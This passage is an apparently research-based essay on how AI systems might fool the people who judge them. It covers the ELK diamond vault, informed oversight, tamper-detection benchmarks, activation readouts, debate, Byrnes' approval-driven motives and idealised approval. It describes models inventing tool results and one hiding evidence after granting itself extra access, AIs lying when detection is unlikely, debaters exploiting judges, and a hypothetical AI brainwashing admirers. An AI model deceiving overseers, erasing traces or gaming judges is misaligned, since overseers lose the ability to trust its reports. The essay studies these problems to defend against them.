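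A rule that consists of following the labels fits every label. To separate "a bridge" from "what people labelled a bridge", a trainer would need a case where the label is mistaken, such as a bridge labelled "no bridge". But that label would count in favour of the wrong rule, and if the trainer corrected it, both rules would fit it again.

In the vault, too, the two reporters give different answers only when people are wrong about the diamond. If people label such a case wrongly, the label supports the human simulator. If someone tells them the truth first, the label supports a simulator of better-informed people. Labels from a judge who knew everything would avoid this problem, but developers cannot collect them.

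*ARC's first technical report*, which announces the work, describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. The alignment researcher John Wentworth had approached the same difficulty from the human side in *The Pointers Problem*. He observes that people care about the real state of the world, not their estimate of it. For example, they want strangers to be happy, not just look happy.

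In Wentworth's main example, an AI shows someone pictures from different possible worlds and asks him to rank them. Some of those worlds contain a genocide in a country he hears little about. He gives a low rank to the few where he happens to see mass graves on the news, and doesn't notice the killings in the others. The AI concludes that he wants mass graves kept out of the news.

Watching what the person does would not correct this, because he may care about people whom his choices will never affect, and his behavior can't reveal that. Having him rank the AI's actions instead of pictures, as Christiano's Hugh does, isn't enough either, because he may lack the concepts to understand those actions. For example, someone from the Middle Ages could hardly rate a proposal for genetic engineering.

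Aiming an AI at the real things people care about is difficult because, as Wentworth points out, some of those things may not exist. A person might sincerely want ghosts to be happy. The AI would make bad predictions if it adopted that person's picture of the world, but its own picture contains no ghosts. The pointers problem is to determine which things in the world, if any, a person's concepts refer to.

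It is much easier to say what "diamond" refers to than what "ghost" refers to. Wentworth thinks even an alien would recognise trees as a pattern worth having a concept for, and the same is presumably true of diamonds. Christiano and his co-authors deliberately limit themselves to questions like whether the diamond is still there, which have plain answers that people would understand. Their problem therefore remains even when it is clear what the concept refers to.

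### The plagiarised essay

Christiano had described an earlier version of the problem, which he called "informed oversight". The AI in the vault example knows far more than its judge, but in informed oversight the AI can fool its judge even if the judge is smarter.

Suppose a machine has to write an original essay using the books in a large library. The judge is slightly cleverer than the machine but has time to look at only a small fraction of the books. If the machine copies from a book he hasn't opened, the essay looks original to him. The machine can fool him even though he is cleverer, because it knows which book it used and he doesn't.

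Let U(y) be the true value of a piece of work y, and B(y) the reward that the judge gives it. Arbital's *Informed oversight* states that rewarding the machine with B makes it pursue U only if B(y) is as good an estimate of U(y) as the machine itself could make. This condition can fail whenever the machine computes something while working that the judge doesn't know.

Sometimes the machine can give the judge the evidence he lacks. If it hands in part of a sudoku solution, the judge may not be able to tell whether the rest can be completed, but the machine can show him the full grid, and he can reward it for doing so. A commenter on the page points out that this does not work when there is a short proof that work is bad but none that it is good. The page's example is a picture that might contain a hidden message, and the essay is similar. The machine could prove that it copied the essay by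 naming the book, but it has no equally short way to prove that the essay is original, and a machine that has copied has no incentive to reveal it.

### Rare detection with a large penalty

William Saunders proposed a way around this in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The judge compares the essay with a few books chosen at random. He will rarely pick the right one, so he makes the penalty inversely proportional to the chance of catching the machine. Saunders takes the principle from Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment must be more severe when it is less certain.

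The robot that insulates walls shows how large the penalty has to be. The real job was worth 6 points to it, and the fake 9 if nobody noticed. A detected fake cost it the 10 points for approval and a further penalty F. With a chance p of detection, the fake is worth

9 − (10 + F) × p

on average. This is less than 6 when F is greater than 3/p − 10. If the owner catches one fake in 1,000, the penalty must therefore exceed 2,990 points, compared with 20 if he catches one in ten.

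In theory this result is strong, because the judge needs only a tiny chance of finding the truth. But it assumes the machine understands the scheme and calculates accordingly. A machine that learns only by trial and error might fake 1,000 walls and have a 37% chance of never being caught, in which case training would have reinforced the faking throughout.

Mistaken accusations also weaken the incentive to be honest. Suppose the owner wrongly finds fault with one real job in 2,000. Each time, an honest robot loses its approval and takes the full penalty. The penalty now has to exceed 5,990 points for honesty to score better than faking, and at that level an honest job is worth only 3 points on average instead of 6. If real jobs fail the inspection as often as fakes, no penalty can make honesty score better.

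Saunders describes how trying to avoid accidental copying would distort the machine's choice of work. Many more people have written about Shakespeare than about an obscure blog post, so the machine will write about the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more valuable. It also has an incentive to prefer work in which copying would be especially hard to find. Saunders suggests adjusting the penalty to the probability of detection in each case, but admits that this probability is hard to know and that the judge might have to use a cautious estimate.

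In the vault, p is zero if the judge has only the video, so 3/p has no finite value. The scheme works only if some inspection would sometimes reveal the theft. Saunders suggests, among other things, inspecting randomly chosen parts of the machine's memory, on the assumption that a deception will show up somewhere in it. Much of the later experimental work has also looked for evidence there.

### Looking for tampering in a model's calculations

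*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault into a test for real models. In its simplest dataset, the vault is a list in a short Python program, and the diamond is an object in the list. Pieces of code written for a "protector" and a "robber" then add, remove or alter things. Three measurements check the result: how shiny the shiniest object is, how hard the hardest one is, and whether the printed description of the vault mentions a diamond.

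All three measurements can be wrong at once. In one program, the robber removes the diamond but a rock of the same hardness remains, and the protector's code has already overwritten the other two measurements so that they always give the desired result.

The researchers trained a small language model to predict the measurements, then tried to make it detect real diamonds without telling it which programs contained fakes. The data included 5,000 simple programs with reliable measurements and 20,000 others whose measurements might not be reliable. Of those 20,000, 40% really kept the diamond and 10% only appeared to, so one in five apparent successes was false.

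One of the more successful techniques learned from failed tampering. If the shine and hardness are right but the description doesn't mention a diamond, something has probably tampered with the measurements. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity, to tell these inconsistent cases from untampered ones. They then applied it to programs in which all three measurements agreed, hoping that successful tampering would look similar inside the model to failed tampering.

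Four techniques beat the simple baselines on the diamond programs but did worse than a probe trained on the true answers. On a set of stories about an AI that had to meet a profit target or fake its accounts, the best technique was far from perfect. On a set of ordinary programming problems, where a wrong program could pass all its tests, no technique closed the large gap between the baselines and a probe trained on the true answers. This dataset was the most realistic of the four, and it contained no failed tampering attempts that left strong evidence.

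These results are encouraging for a model with only 350 million parameters, the size used for the diamond programs. But people wrote the tampering code by hand, and no AI was trying to avoid the detector.

### Reading out what a model knows

The simplest way to find out what a current language model knows is to read the reasoning it writes before answering. But this reasoning does not always reveal why the model behaved as it did, as Bazzani and Mossing point out in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). For example, during the training of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, researchers found cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's output mentioned grading. This is a reason to look for methods that don't depend on what a model writes.

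Some of these methods use no human labels, so they avoid the labelling mistakes that favour a human simulator. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) reports that such training can match or exceed human supervision on a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. The technique searches for a set of true-or-false labels that are logically consistent and that the model can easily predict from one another.

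Truth should have both properties, but other features may have them too. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) warns that a dataset may contain features that are more prominent to the model than truth and that people cannot detect. It describes as unclear whether these methods will work on tasks beyond human ability. In the vault example, the answers a well-informed observer would give are also consistent with one another, so this search could also find the human simulator.

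*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the human judges but trains a model under evaluations of different standards, with information about which standard applies. It then asks the model to behave as if an ideal evaluator were checking. A model that had learned the pattern might tell the truth even where no real evaluator could check it. Or it might behave as if the evaluator were the most diligent possible human, who checks all 100 weaknesses of the camera but knows nothing about the transistors.

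*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes models trained to take in another model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and answer questions about them in plain language. In one test, the oracle had to find a secret word that the other model had learned to hint at but never state. In another, it had to discover that further training had made a model misbehave. The researchers had planted these secrets, so they could check the oracle's answers.

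No one needs to know the answer during a natural language autoencoder's main training. One model describes an activation in words, and a second model tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. The reward increases as the rebuilt activation gets closer to the original. Bazzani and Mossing tested how well this method reveals things a model knows but doesn't report.

Researchers asked Qwen3-8B, a small open model, about the age of a blog's author, the period in which a book was written, or the native language of an essay's author. The model was given either the text or descriptions of its own activations while reading the text. It answered more accurately from the descriptions with almost all of the 32 ways of asking. The model had evidently picked up information from the text that it could not use when asked directly.

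This is close to what the vault requires, except that Qwen had no reason to hide an author's age. Claude Opus 4.8, a much more capable model, could infer these facts far better from the text. The test therefore measures knowledge that a weak model has trouble expressing, which may differ from knowledge that a strong model withholds.

Two other cases come closer to a stolen diamond. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen clerical tasks with a broken tool, and kept the cases in which the model invented a result without admitting it. They then checked descriptions of its activations for phrases like "mock license records", which suggest that the model represented the result as invented. They also recount Anthropic's investigation of an early version of its model Claude Mythos Preview, which had found a way to give itself extra access to a computer system and then removed the evidence. Descriptions of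 that model's activations characterised the removal as an attempt to avoid detection.

The descriptions also contain many false claims. Bazzani and Mossing reduced these by having another model reward claims that it could verify from the text and penalise those it could show to be false. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vague, so they did it only briefly at the end. The checker can verify claims about the text, but it cannot independently confirm claims about the model's hidden knowledge, which are the ones an auditor needs most.

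Longer training also made some results worse, even as the second model's copies kept improving. The descriptions are rewarded for helping to rebuild an activation, and a fact that matters to people may contribute very little to that. Several entrants to the 2022 competition had proposed a similar reward for the vault's reporter. The Alignment Research Center objected that the reporter could pass on information in code, for instance through its choice of words or arbitrary answers to questions that people cannot check. Bazzani and Mossing mention a simpler shortcut, repeating the original text.

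### Helping the judge by debate

Instead of looking inside the model, developers can have a second model argue against it. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems defend opposing answers and a judge decides between them. This gives one system a reason to raise objections that a plagiarizing system would withhold.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, using questions about little-known scientific and technological developments. Each person first chose between two statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. For comparison, other people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for one statement whether it was true or not.

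| Help given | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The debate group began with more wrong answers, so it had more room to improve, and it was still wrong 42% of the time afterwards. When the researchers asked about a related topic instead of the one debated, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. That rise could easily be chance (p = 1.0), so it hardly supports their claim that the benefit carried over. When groups of people took a weighted vote after a debate, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

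Debate gave mixed results with AI judges, which a developer would need for large-scale training. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% with no debate to 90.4% with it, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%. The fall was not statistically significant.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) offers an explanation for such differences. In its version of debate, a strong model solves a programming problem or a visual puzzle, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution, and a weaker model judges whether it is correct. The paper compares this with a judge that hears only the first model's defence of its own work. The critic helped in three of five combinations of models, mainly by reducing the rate at which the judge accepted wrong solutions, which fell by 7 to 10 percentage points.

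In the other two combinations, the critic was no better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions. The judge also checked less after a critique, and summarised the critic's opinion as testimony instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps if it has more knowledge than the judge and the judge verifies its claims, though they present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five combinations. Further rounds of argument added no measurable benefit to the first critique, so the useful part of debate may take little compute.

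Training the debaters adds another risk, because it rewards them for persuading the judge. Carro and colleagues cite one 2026 experiment in which debate training reduced cheating compared with ordinary AI feedback, and another in which accuracy in mathematics improved but the debaters learned to exploit the judge.

Debate should work well for the plagiarised essay, because a critic that has found the copied book can name it and the judge can compare the passages. Debate is harder to use for the vault. A critic might claim that the thief has put a picture in front of the lens, and the judge could send someone to look if the vault has a door and the plan has not yet gone ahead. But if the theft depends on a fact about transistors that the judge cannot understand or test, he has only one model's claim that the diamond is safe, another's claim that it is gone, and a video that fits both.

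## People who would refuse approval won by a trick

A judge who cannot check a system's claims has to hope that it would not try to fool him. Some people care a great deal about what others think of them but would not want a good opinion won by cheating. Steven Byrnes argues that human pride shows how approval can resist deception, because people who act from pride may already choose the way Christiano wanted his approval-directed agent to choose.

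*“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* gives the example of a man called Alex who greatly admires Hugh, who prizes honesty, and would love to have his approval. Suppose Alex thinks of a way to trick Hugh into believing that Alex is honest, and is sure it would work. If he cared only about Hugh's later opinion, he would go ahead. But while he is still thinking about the plan, he imagines Hugh being appalled by it. The plan then feels bad, so he drops it.

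The real Hugh would have been impressed once the trick had worked, but the imagined Hugh knows about the trick because Alex does, and he objects before it starts. Demski saw the same feature in Christiano's design, where the present human's judgment decides between plans.

The admired person does not have to be able to observe anything. Byrnes mentions people who care how they would look to Jesus or to a cartoon character. Alex only has to believe that Hugh values honesty, even if the real Hugh is less honest than Alex thinks. Byrnes claims only that the imagined disapproval counts against the trick, and he allows that Alex might carry it out anyway if he had strong enough reasons.

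### A reward for being liked

Byrnes explains Alex's reaction with a hypothetical innate drive he calls "Approval Reward". He thinks the brain has something like the reward function of a reinforcement learning system, in which pain is bad and eating when hungry is good. *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions* (2025) describes the social part of this function. When you and a friend are paying attention to each other, you get a reward if she seems pleased and a penalty if she seems displeased. Imagining her reaction has a similar but weaker effect.

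In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, which he first posted in 2024 and later released as a preprint, Byrnes suggests how the brain might do this:

1. Innate detectors in the brainstem and hypothalamus respond to things like faces, voices and the way people walk, and signal that another person is there.
2. The brain learns which thoughts go with this signal, so that thinking about an absent person can also set it off. In the same way, someone who fears spiders reacts on hearing that there is one behind him.
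3. The signal briefly draws attention away from one's own bodily feelings. If the brain represents a feeling at that moment, it can treat the feeling as the other person's.
4. If the other person is a friend, his pleasure then produces a reward and his displeasure a penalty.

The same circuit would produce both compassion and a wish to be liked. It responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about you. Wanting them to feel good then amounts to wanting them to feel good about you.

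*Social drives 2* (2025) adds an account of pride. Byrnes thinks that people get small doses of Approval Reward when they imagine how they look to those they admire, perhaps 10,000 times a day and often without noticing. For example, a teenager whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud when he puts on a pair at home.

Engineers usually reward machines differently. Byrnes points out in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (2025) that a penalty for lying has the same effect on a machine as a penalty for getting caught, because it arrives only when someone catches the lie. If a person secretly pressed a reward button whenever a robot followed the rules, Byrnes would expect the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following them. Approval Reward depends on what a person is thinking, so Alex feels the penalty while still only considering the trick.

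Anyone can confirm from experience that people feel pride and imagine what others would think of them, but the brain circuit in Byrnes's sketch is conjecture. He calls this part "new and speculative", and he told a reader that, as far as he knows, scientists have not yet identified the groups of neurons that would mark someone as a friend or an enemy.

Other researchers disagree about how much of this people inherit. Cadenas (2023), in *The Role of Social Reinforcement in Norm Transmission and Cultural Evolution*, argues that social approval and disapproval have shaped behaviour by reinforcement since early in human history. Heyes, in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, disputes the view that people genetically inherit mechanisms specialised for processing social rules, and proposes a cultural explanation. Her criticism might not apply to Byrnes's drive, which responds to other people's feelings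 rather than to rules. But if people get most of this from culture, a machine with the drive and no human upbringing might turn out quite differently. Byrnes warns that an AI would not grow up in a human body, at human speed, among people.

### Taking the credit for someone else's proof

Byrnes also considers a mathematician who wants to solve the Riemann hypothesis, an open problem about the distribution of prime numbers. He expects the mathematician to refuse a pill that leaves a false memory of having solved it, because the mathematician wants to understand something and to have people admire him, and the pill provides neither. Byrnes thinks the mathematician would regard a drug that only reproduced the pleasure of success as a kind of cocaine.

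In a third, more tempting offer, someone secretly gives him a correct proof and lets him take all the credit. The admiration would be real, although he had not earned it. Byrnes thinks at least some people would accept. He attributes other people's refusal to their social instincts, since many people dislike the thought of being admired under false pretences.

The mathematician's colleagues would see the same proof whoever had written it, so the same-evidence argument applies to their admiration. If he wants only to be admired, he loses nothing by taking the offer. But he has a reason to refuse if, like Alex, he judges the offer by imagining what someone who knew where the proof came from would think.

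Some people would accept approval won by a trick, which makes things harder for anyone who hopes to copy human pride. Byrnes thinks that nearly everyone has Approval Reward, except perhaps some sociopaths, so the people who would accept presumably have it too. An engineer who built this drive into a machine would therefore still need to know what makes other people refuse.

### Pride or a slight fear of being caught

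Byrnes makes much of the case against his own idea in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), partly through an argument between an imagined pessimist and optimist. The pessimist points out that when Byrnes is tempted to say something dishonest, he pictures getting caught and feeling ashamed, because getting caught is at least slightly plausible. The pessimist argues that an AI far more capable than people could think of lies that nobody had any realistic chance of discovering, and nothing would stop it from telling them.

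Suppose that a lie gains someone 5 points and that he loses 100 to shame if he is caught. A fearful person weighs only these two amounts. A proud person also loses 8 points by lying, whether or not anyone finds out.

| Chance of getting caught | Fearful person's average result from lying | Proud person's average result from lying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 10 − 8 = −13 |
| 1% | 5 − 1 = 4 | 5 − 1 − 8 = −4 |
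| 0% | 5 | 5 − 8 = −3 |

At a 10% risk of being caught, neither person lies, so an observer can't tell them apart. Below 5%, the fearful person starts lying. Someone who tested an AI while people could still catch it fairly often would see only the first case. Byrnes warns that an AI held back by fear alone would wait until it had a very good plan.

The optimist replies that Byrnes has misread his own feelings. Byrnes worries about getting caught even in lies that the other person would hardly mind. Yet if he is confident that he is right, he is comfortable disagreeing with someone in public, even when he knows that the person will be annoyed and think less of him. If he mainly feared disapproval, he should worry more about the disagreement than about the lies. Byrnes concludes that he takes pride in being honest and correct, and fears failing at that.

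This is one man's introspection, and he describes himself as more neurotic than most. He has also said that some people act on their self-image when they are confident nobody will ever find out, or even when they expect the people they care about most to despise them for it. But he presents this as his belief about people and gives no measurements.

*Social drives 2* makes a more cautious claim. Suppose a woman is certain that a friend will never learn of something he would disapprove of. Byrnes thinks Approval Reward still discourages her from doing it, though perhaps only a little, because the situation resembles earlier ones in which she got caught. Her certainty doesn't remove this reluctance straight away. He compares her to someone sitting on a sealed box with a giant spider inside, who is anxious despite knowing that it can't get out.

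If he is right about this, honesty that nobody can check is hard to interpret even in an experiment. Researchers might ask 600 people to roll a die in private and pay $10 to anyone who reports a six. No one can expose an individual liar, but honest reports should include about 100 sixes. If 200 people report a six, about 100 of the 500 who rolled something else have lied, and the other 400 have given up $10 they could safely have taken. Some of those 400 may have been too proud to lie, and others may have felt watched even though they knew they weren't.

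The experimenter saves $4,000 either way. The difference could matter a great deal for an AI, because a vague feeling of being watched might fade after it had lied a few thousand times without being caught.

### Remaking the admirers

A system that wanted people's admiration could also do something more drastic than lie to them. The pessimist expects a superintelligence with this desire to brainwash people into adoring fans, then alter their brains so they could feel far more adulation than any human can now. These fans would be an easier-to-produce substitute for sincere admirers, much as Yudkowsky's mannequins were for happy people.

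Byrnes accepts that Approval Reward creates some desires of this kind, aimed at being admired in the future. He argues that it also creates pride, which judges what one is doing now. A person who wants to act as a cartoon hero would approve of has no reason to brainwash the hero, who does not exist. (The pessimist objects that some people write themselves into fan fiction and have the hero compliment them. The optimist tells him to shush.)

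But the same machine would have both kinds of desire, and the pessimist also worries about how they would interact. Byrnes's AI would also have "Sympathy Reward", which makes other people's pleasure rewarding. Alone, this could lead a powerful AI to keep everyone on heroin. Pride in following human norms should prevent that. However, the AI might follow the norms at every step while gradually shifting them, until people no longer objected to the drug. They would then approve sincerely, like the man whom conspiracy theories had converted.

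The optimist answers that an AI with enough foresight to bring this about could also notice itself doing so, and would be ashamed. He adds that the strength of Sympathy Reward is adjustable. Since it overrides everything else when extremely strong and does nothing when extremely weak, some setting in between should let it influence the AI without taking over. The pessimist accepts this argument, though he doesn't consider it conclusive, and both agree that nobody knows the right setting. Even if developers found one that worked in an early system, they would have to show that it still worked once the system had far more ways of influencing people.

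Human experience with power gives some support to each side. The pessimist points out that people tend to start behaving badly or irrationally when they have unchecked power over others, or no social contact at all. He suspects that pride fades unless a person occasionally receives real approval or gets caught. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble. But Byrnes concedes that Lee's power was never absolute, so his example is weak evidence about an AI that nobody could stop.

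After going back and forth for a long time, Byrnes thinks some virtuous motives can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if they develop in the right way.

### Seeming honest may be easier to learn

Byrnes distinguishes two ways someone can come to take pride in a trait, which he treats as ends of a spectrum. His example is a man who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. On the "person-first" route, the man's friends or favourite celebrities think knowing about wine is impressive, so he learns about it and feels proud when he imagines their approval. On the "desire-first" route, he simply loves wine, comes to admire other people who share his enthusiasm, and then takes pride in being the kind of person they would admire.

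In the person-first route, which looks like the obvious one for an AI, developers would pick an honest person, Hugh, and make the AI want his approval. They might even use software that recognises him on video, so that the reward responds only to him. But they could not control which feature of his approval the AI learned from. Hugh would express approval every time he approved of the AI, but sometimes his approval would have nothing to do with honesty.

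For this reason Byrnes expects the AI to learn to come across as someone Hugh approves of, and to lie when that works. He also thinks seeming honest is easier to learn than being honest. A system that constantly predicts what will happen next has to model how it appears to Hugh, because that affects what Hugh does next. Developers could try to stop training after the AI becomes honest and before it learns to fake honesty, but Byrnes doubts that honesty would come first.

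This is a problem for the story of Alex. The Hugh he imagines objects to the trick only if Alex has learned that Hugh hates deceit. If Alex has instead learned that Hugh hates discovering deceit, the imagined Hugh won't object to a perfect trick. Alex could have learned either lesson from Hugh's reactions over the years, since Hugh has only reacted to lies he discovered.

Byrnes therefore prefers the desire-first route. He would give the AI an innate dislike of confusion and a delight in understanding things. It might then admire people who think and explain clearly, and come to take pride in telling others the truth. He believes something like this made him scrupulous about honesty.

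Disliking confusion would not make an AI safe, because an accurate picture of the world is just as useful to a liar. The AI would also need to take pride in telling the truth, and Byrnes says he has only a hazy understanding of how that pride develops from wanting to know the truth. He used to attribute part of this development to people's mistaken assumption that others share their interests. A very intelligent AI would probably correct that mistake and might then stop being honest. He now leans towards some kind of "cross-talk" between thoughts about oneself and thoughts about others, which would not involve a false belief, but he has not worked out the details.

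He would still want the AI to care somewhat about the approval of real people, because it has to share its discoveries with them and because the wish for approval can bring respect for other people's preferences as well as sycophancy. He has in mind a "truth-seeking disagreeable nerd", an AI that tries to work out what people should do about the danger of superintelligence and tells them even if they won't like it. He thinks an AI that took pride in being helpful would do this badly, because most people don't consider it helpful to keep pressing a point that someone else wants to drop.

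Byrnes calls this plan his favourite but expects it to fail. He is writing about hypothetical future machines that learn roughly as a human brain does. He doesn't expect language models to reach human-level general intelligence, and he takes no side on whether the approval-seeking habits they picked up by imitating people would last in more powerful versions. A machine trained mainly by reinforcement would have no Approval Reward unless its programmers added it, and Byrnes says nobody yet knows how to do that.

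### Correcting the imagined judge

In a comment on the story of Alex and Hugh, Wei Dai, who also writes about AI safety, asked how anyone could ground imagined approval in reality. He saw no feedback that would correct the imagined judge if it began to approve of things that are not good. The real Hugh could correct Alex only if he learned what the imagined Hugh had been approving of, and a cartoon character could never correct him.

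Dai also doubted that the motive was common where it would be most useful. He could not think of anyone in philosophy or long-term strategy who worked mainly for the imagined approval of fictional or historical figures. He thought people in those fields mostly want the approval of other living people.

Byrnes replied that the post contained no plan for building anything. He was studying an unusual human motive much as the Wright brothers studied soaring birds, without meaning to copy it exactly. He argued that if even a few people sometimes act this way, a brain can do it, and he can try to find out how. This is a fair answer to the point about how common the motive is, but it leaves open what would correct the imagined judge.

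In his July 2026 post, he returns to the problem in a more general form, which he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". Suppose some source of feedback labels an AI's actions as honest or dishonest, and these labels shape its gut reactions. The developers can let the labels keep changing those reactions, or stop the updates at some point.

If developers keep training the AI on labels, it will eventually reach situations, perhaps because of new technology, in which the labels no longer match what the developers meant. If they stop, the world and the AI's understanding of it will keep changing until the reactions the AI learned lose their original meaning. For example, an AI that had learned to feel bad about false statements might feel nothing about misleading people through a future technology that involved no statements.

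The first option would supply the feedback that Dai found missing, but it can also corrupt the imagined judge. Suppose the imagined Hugh dislikes flattering half-truths, but Alex lets a few slip anyway. The real Hugh enjoys 95% of them and reacts with 2 points of warmth. He sees through the other 5% and reacts with −10. On average, a half-truth earns 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 10 = 1.4 points. If a candid remark earns 1 point, the more closely the imagined Hugh follows the real Hugh's reactions, the more he will come to favour half-truths.

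Byrnes finds both options intuitively unacceptable. For a while he kept rejecting one approach because of the first problem and the next because of the second, until no solution seemed possible. He then decided that this was a mistake, because people face the same dilemma whether or not anyone ever builds such an AI.

Byrnes now leans mostly towards letting the updates continue, as they do in people. His plan would postpone some of the trouble, because the AI would discuss new technologies with people before anyone used them, but philosophical reasoning alone might still change how the AI understood its own values. He also hopes that the AI would use foresight to protect the values that mattered to it. By then it would need to care about being honest, because an AI that cared only about seeming honest would protect that value instead.

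## What better-informed people would approve of

Alex's imagined Hugh can object to a trick because he knows everything Alex knows about it. Some proposals for very capable AI define the judge as having this kind of knowledge. The machine must pursue idealised approval, which means working out what people would approve of if they knew more or had thought for longer.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this approach indirect normativity and examines it in *Superintelligence* (2014). The designers specify a process for finding a standard of good and bad, rather than the standard itself. They build the machine to carry out that process and to adopt the resulting standard. The machine might investigate what idealised versions of its designers would want it to do. EA Forum's *Indirect normativity* gives the similar example of what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions.

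This approach makes sense if people's present values probably contain mistakes. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)* uses the ancient Greeks as an example. If they had programmed a superintelligence, they would have told it to promote personal virtues, including a glorious death in battle.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known version is ten years older than Bostrom's book. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduces it with the example of Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is there, when it is in box B. Yudkowsky says that Fred's decision is to take box A but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose box B if he knew where the diamond was.

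Coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV, extends this idea to humankind. Yudkowsky defines it as "our wish" under eight conditions:

- "if we knew more": Fred learns which box holds the diamond.
- "thought faster": a man who plans to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks would see a simpler way after another week's thought.
- "were more the people we wished we were": Fred has decided to kill Steve out of hatred, but he believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. His volition doesn't include the killing.
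- "had grown up farther together": the extrapolation covers people's influence on one another, not just what each would become alone in a padded cell.
- "where the extrapolation converges rather than diverges": if nobody can predict what people would decide, the machine leaves their options open.
- "where our wishes cohere rather than interfere": the machine acts on strong agreement, which is different from a majority. A weak, confused preference of 60% of people might lose to a strong, clear preference of 10%.
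- "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated": people's own wishes settle which of their desires should count.
- "interpreted as we wish that interpreted": the process can rewrite or replace itself if people would want that.

Yudkowsky wanted the machine to give more weight to objections than to requests. In his example, there is an 80% chance that people's distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons that nobody alive can understand. The machine shouldn't encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake on that basis, but it probably should stop them from destroying the cheesecake they have. He soon began to doubt whether such rules belonged in the starting design, because CEV was only meant to be a starting point, used mainly to find out what people would want in its place. If their wishes turned out too chaotic to extrapolate, the attempt was supposed to fail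 visibly and safely.

### Christiano's mathematical version

Yudkowsky called his own definition poetic. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, tried to state a goal of this kind precisely enough for mathematics. His announcement of the work, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, and the discussion below it describe the main parts:

1. H is a mathematical model of one particular person's brain. The definition picks it out by a brute-force search for a model that explains scans of that brain.
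2. T is an idealised computer with unlimited memory and running time.
3. H works with T for as long as he likes. He can make himself a pleasant place to live, create colleagues, and simulate worlds like Earth.
4. H finally outputs a number, U. The real machine tries to make U as high as possible.

The number can reflect what happens in the real world because H can simulate the machine, watch what it does, and give a higher number if it behaves well. Nobody runs the whole calculation, because the machine only has to reason about the likely result.

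Christiano claimed that, as far as he knew, this was the first precise goal that "does not obviously lead to terrible consequences". He did not think it solved the problem of controlling AI, and he told readers not to run a machine with this goal.

### Why an informed judge can tell the fake apart

An ordinary judge's approval is A(e(w)), where w is what really happened and e(w) is what he can observe of it. Idealised approval is I(w), so it can differ between a real outcome and a fake even when e(w) is the same for both. For example, an informed judge knows that the thief has taken the diamond even if the camera shows it still in place.

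But a judge who knows about a swap may not mind it, so the reply also requires people's attitudes to be mostly about the world and not about their own impressions of it. Robert Nozick gave the best-known argument for this in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank with electrodes attached to their brains. They would believe they were writing a great novel or making a friend, and wouldn't know about the tank. Nozick thought people have good reason to refuse, because they want to do certain things and be a certain kind of person, and the machine provides only the experience of doing and being these things.

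Petersen (2020), in *Machines learning values*, recalls that Everitt and Hutter also distinguished an agent that seeks reward signals, which would enter Nozick's experience machine, from one that scores the state of the world, which generally would not.

Shelly Kagan's *Normative Ethics* (1998) describes a businessman who dies content, believing that his family loves him, his neighbours respect him and his company is thriving. In fact, his wife has been unfaithful, his children are nice to him only so that they can borrow the car, and his neighbours pretend to respect him because he gives to charity. His business partner has been stealing from the company, which will soon go bankrupt. Most readers feel that something went badly wrong in his life, even though he never noticed.

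Survey results are more mixed. In the 2020 PhilPapers survey, about 13% of professional philosophers favoured entering the experience machine and 77% favoured staying out. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard instead asked students whether they would want to leave if they learned that they were already in such a machine by mistake.

| What they learned about their real life | Preferred to stay in the machine |
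|---|---|
| They were prisoners in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| Nothing specific | 46% |
| They were multimillionaire artists living in Monaco | 50% |

If contact with reality mattered more than anything else, most of the prisoners would have left. The figure for Monaco suggests that many people were attached to the life they knew, since a rich artist's life is presumably pleasant too. The same attachment may partly explain why people refuse in Nozick's original version, where they have to give up their real lives to enter.

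Eden Lin avoids this problem in *How to Use the Experience Machine* (2016) by comparing two lives that feel exactly the same, only one of which is real. Lin asks which life is better for the person living it, without anyone having to move from one to the other. This comparison is also the closest match to undetectable substitution, because the person could never notice the difference.

De Brigard's participants knew about the illusion, and many still chose it. An informed judge may therefore approve of a fake. If he does, a system that supplies it has not deceived him, so the objection fails for a different reason.

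### If nobody ever finds out

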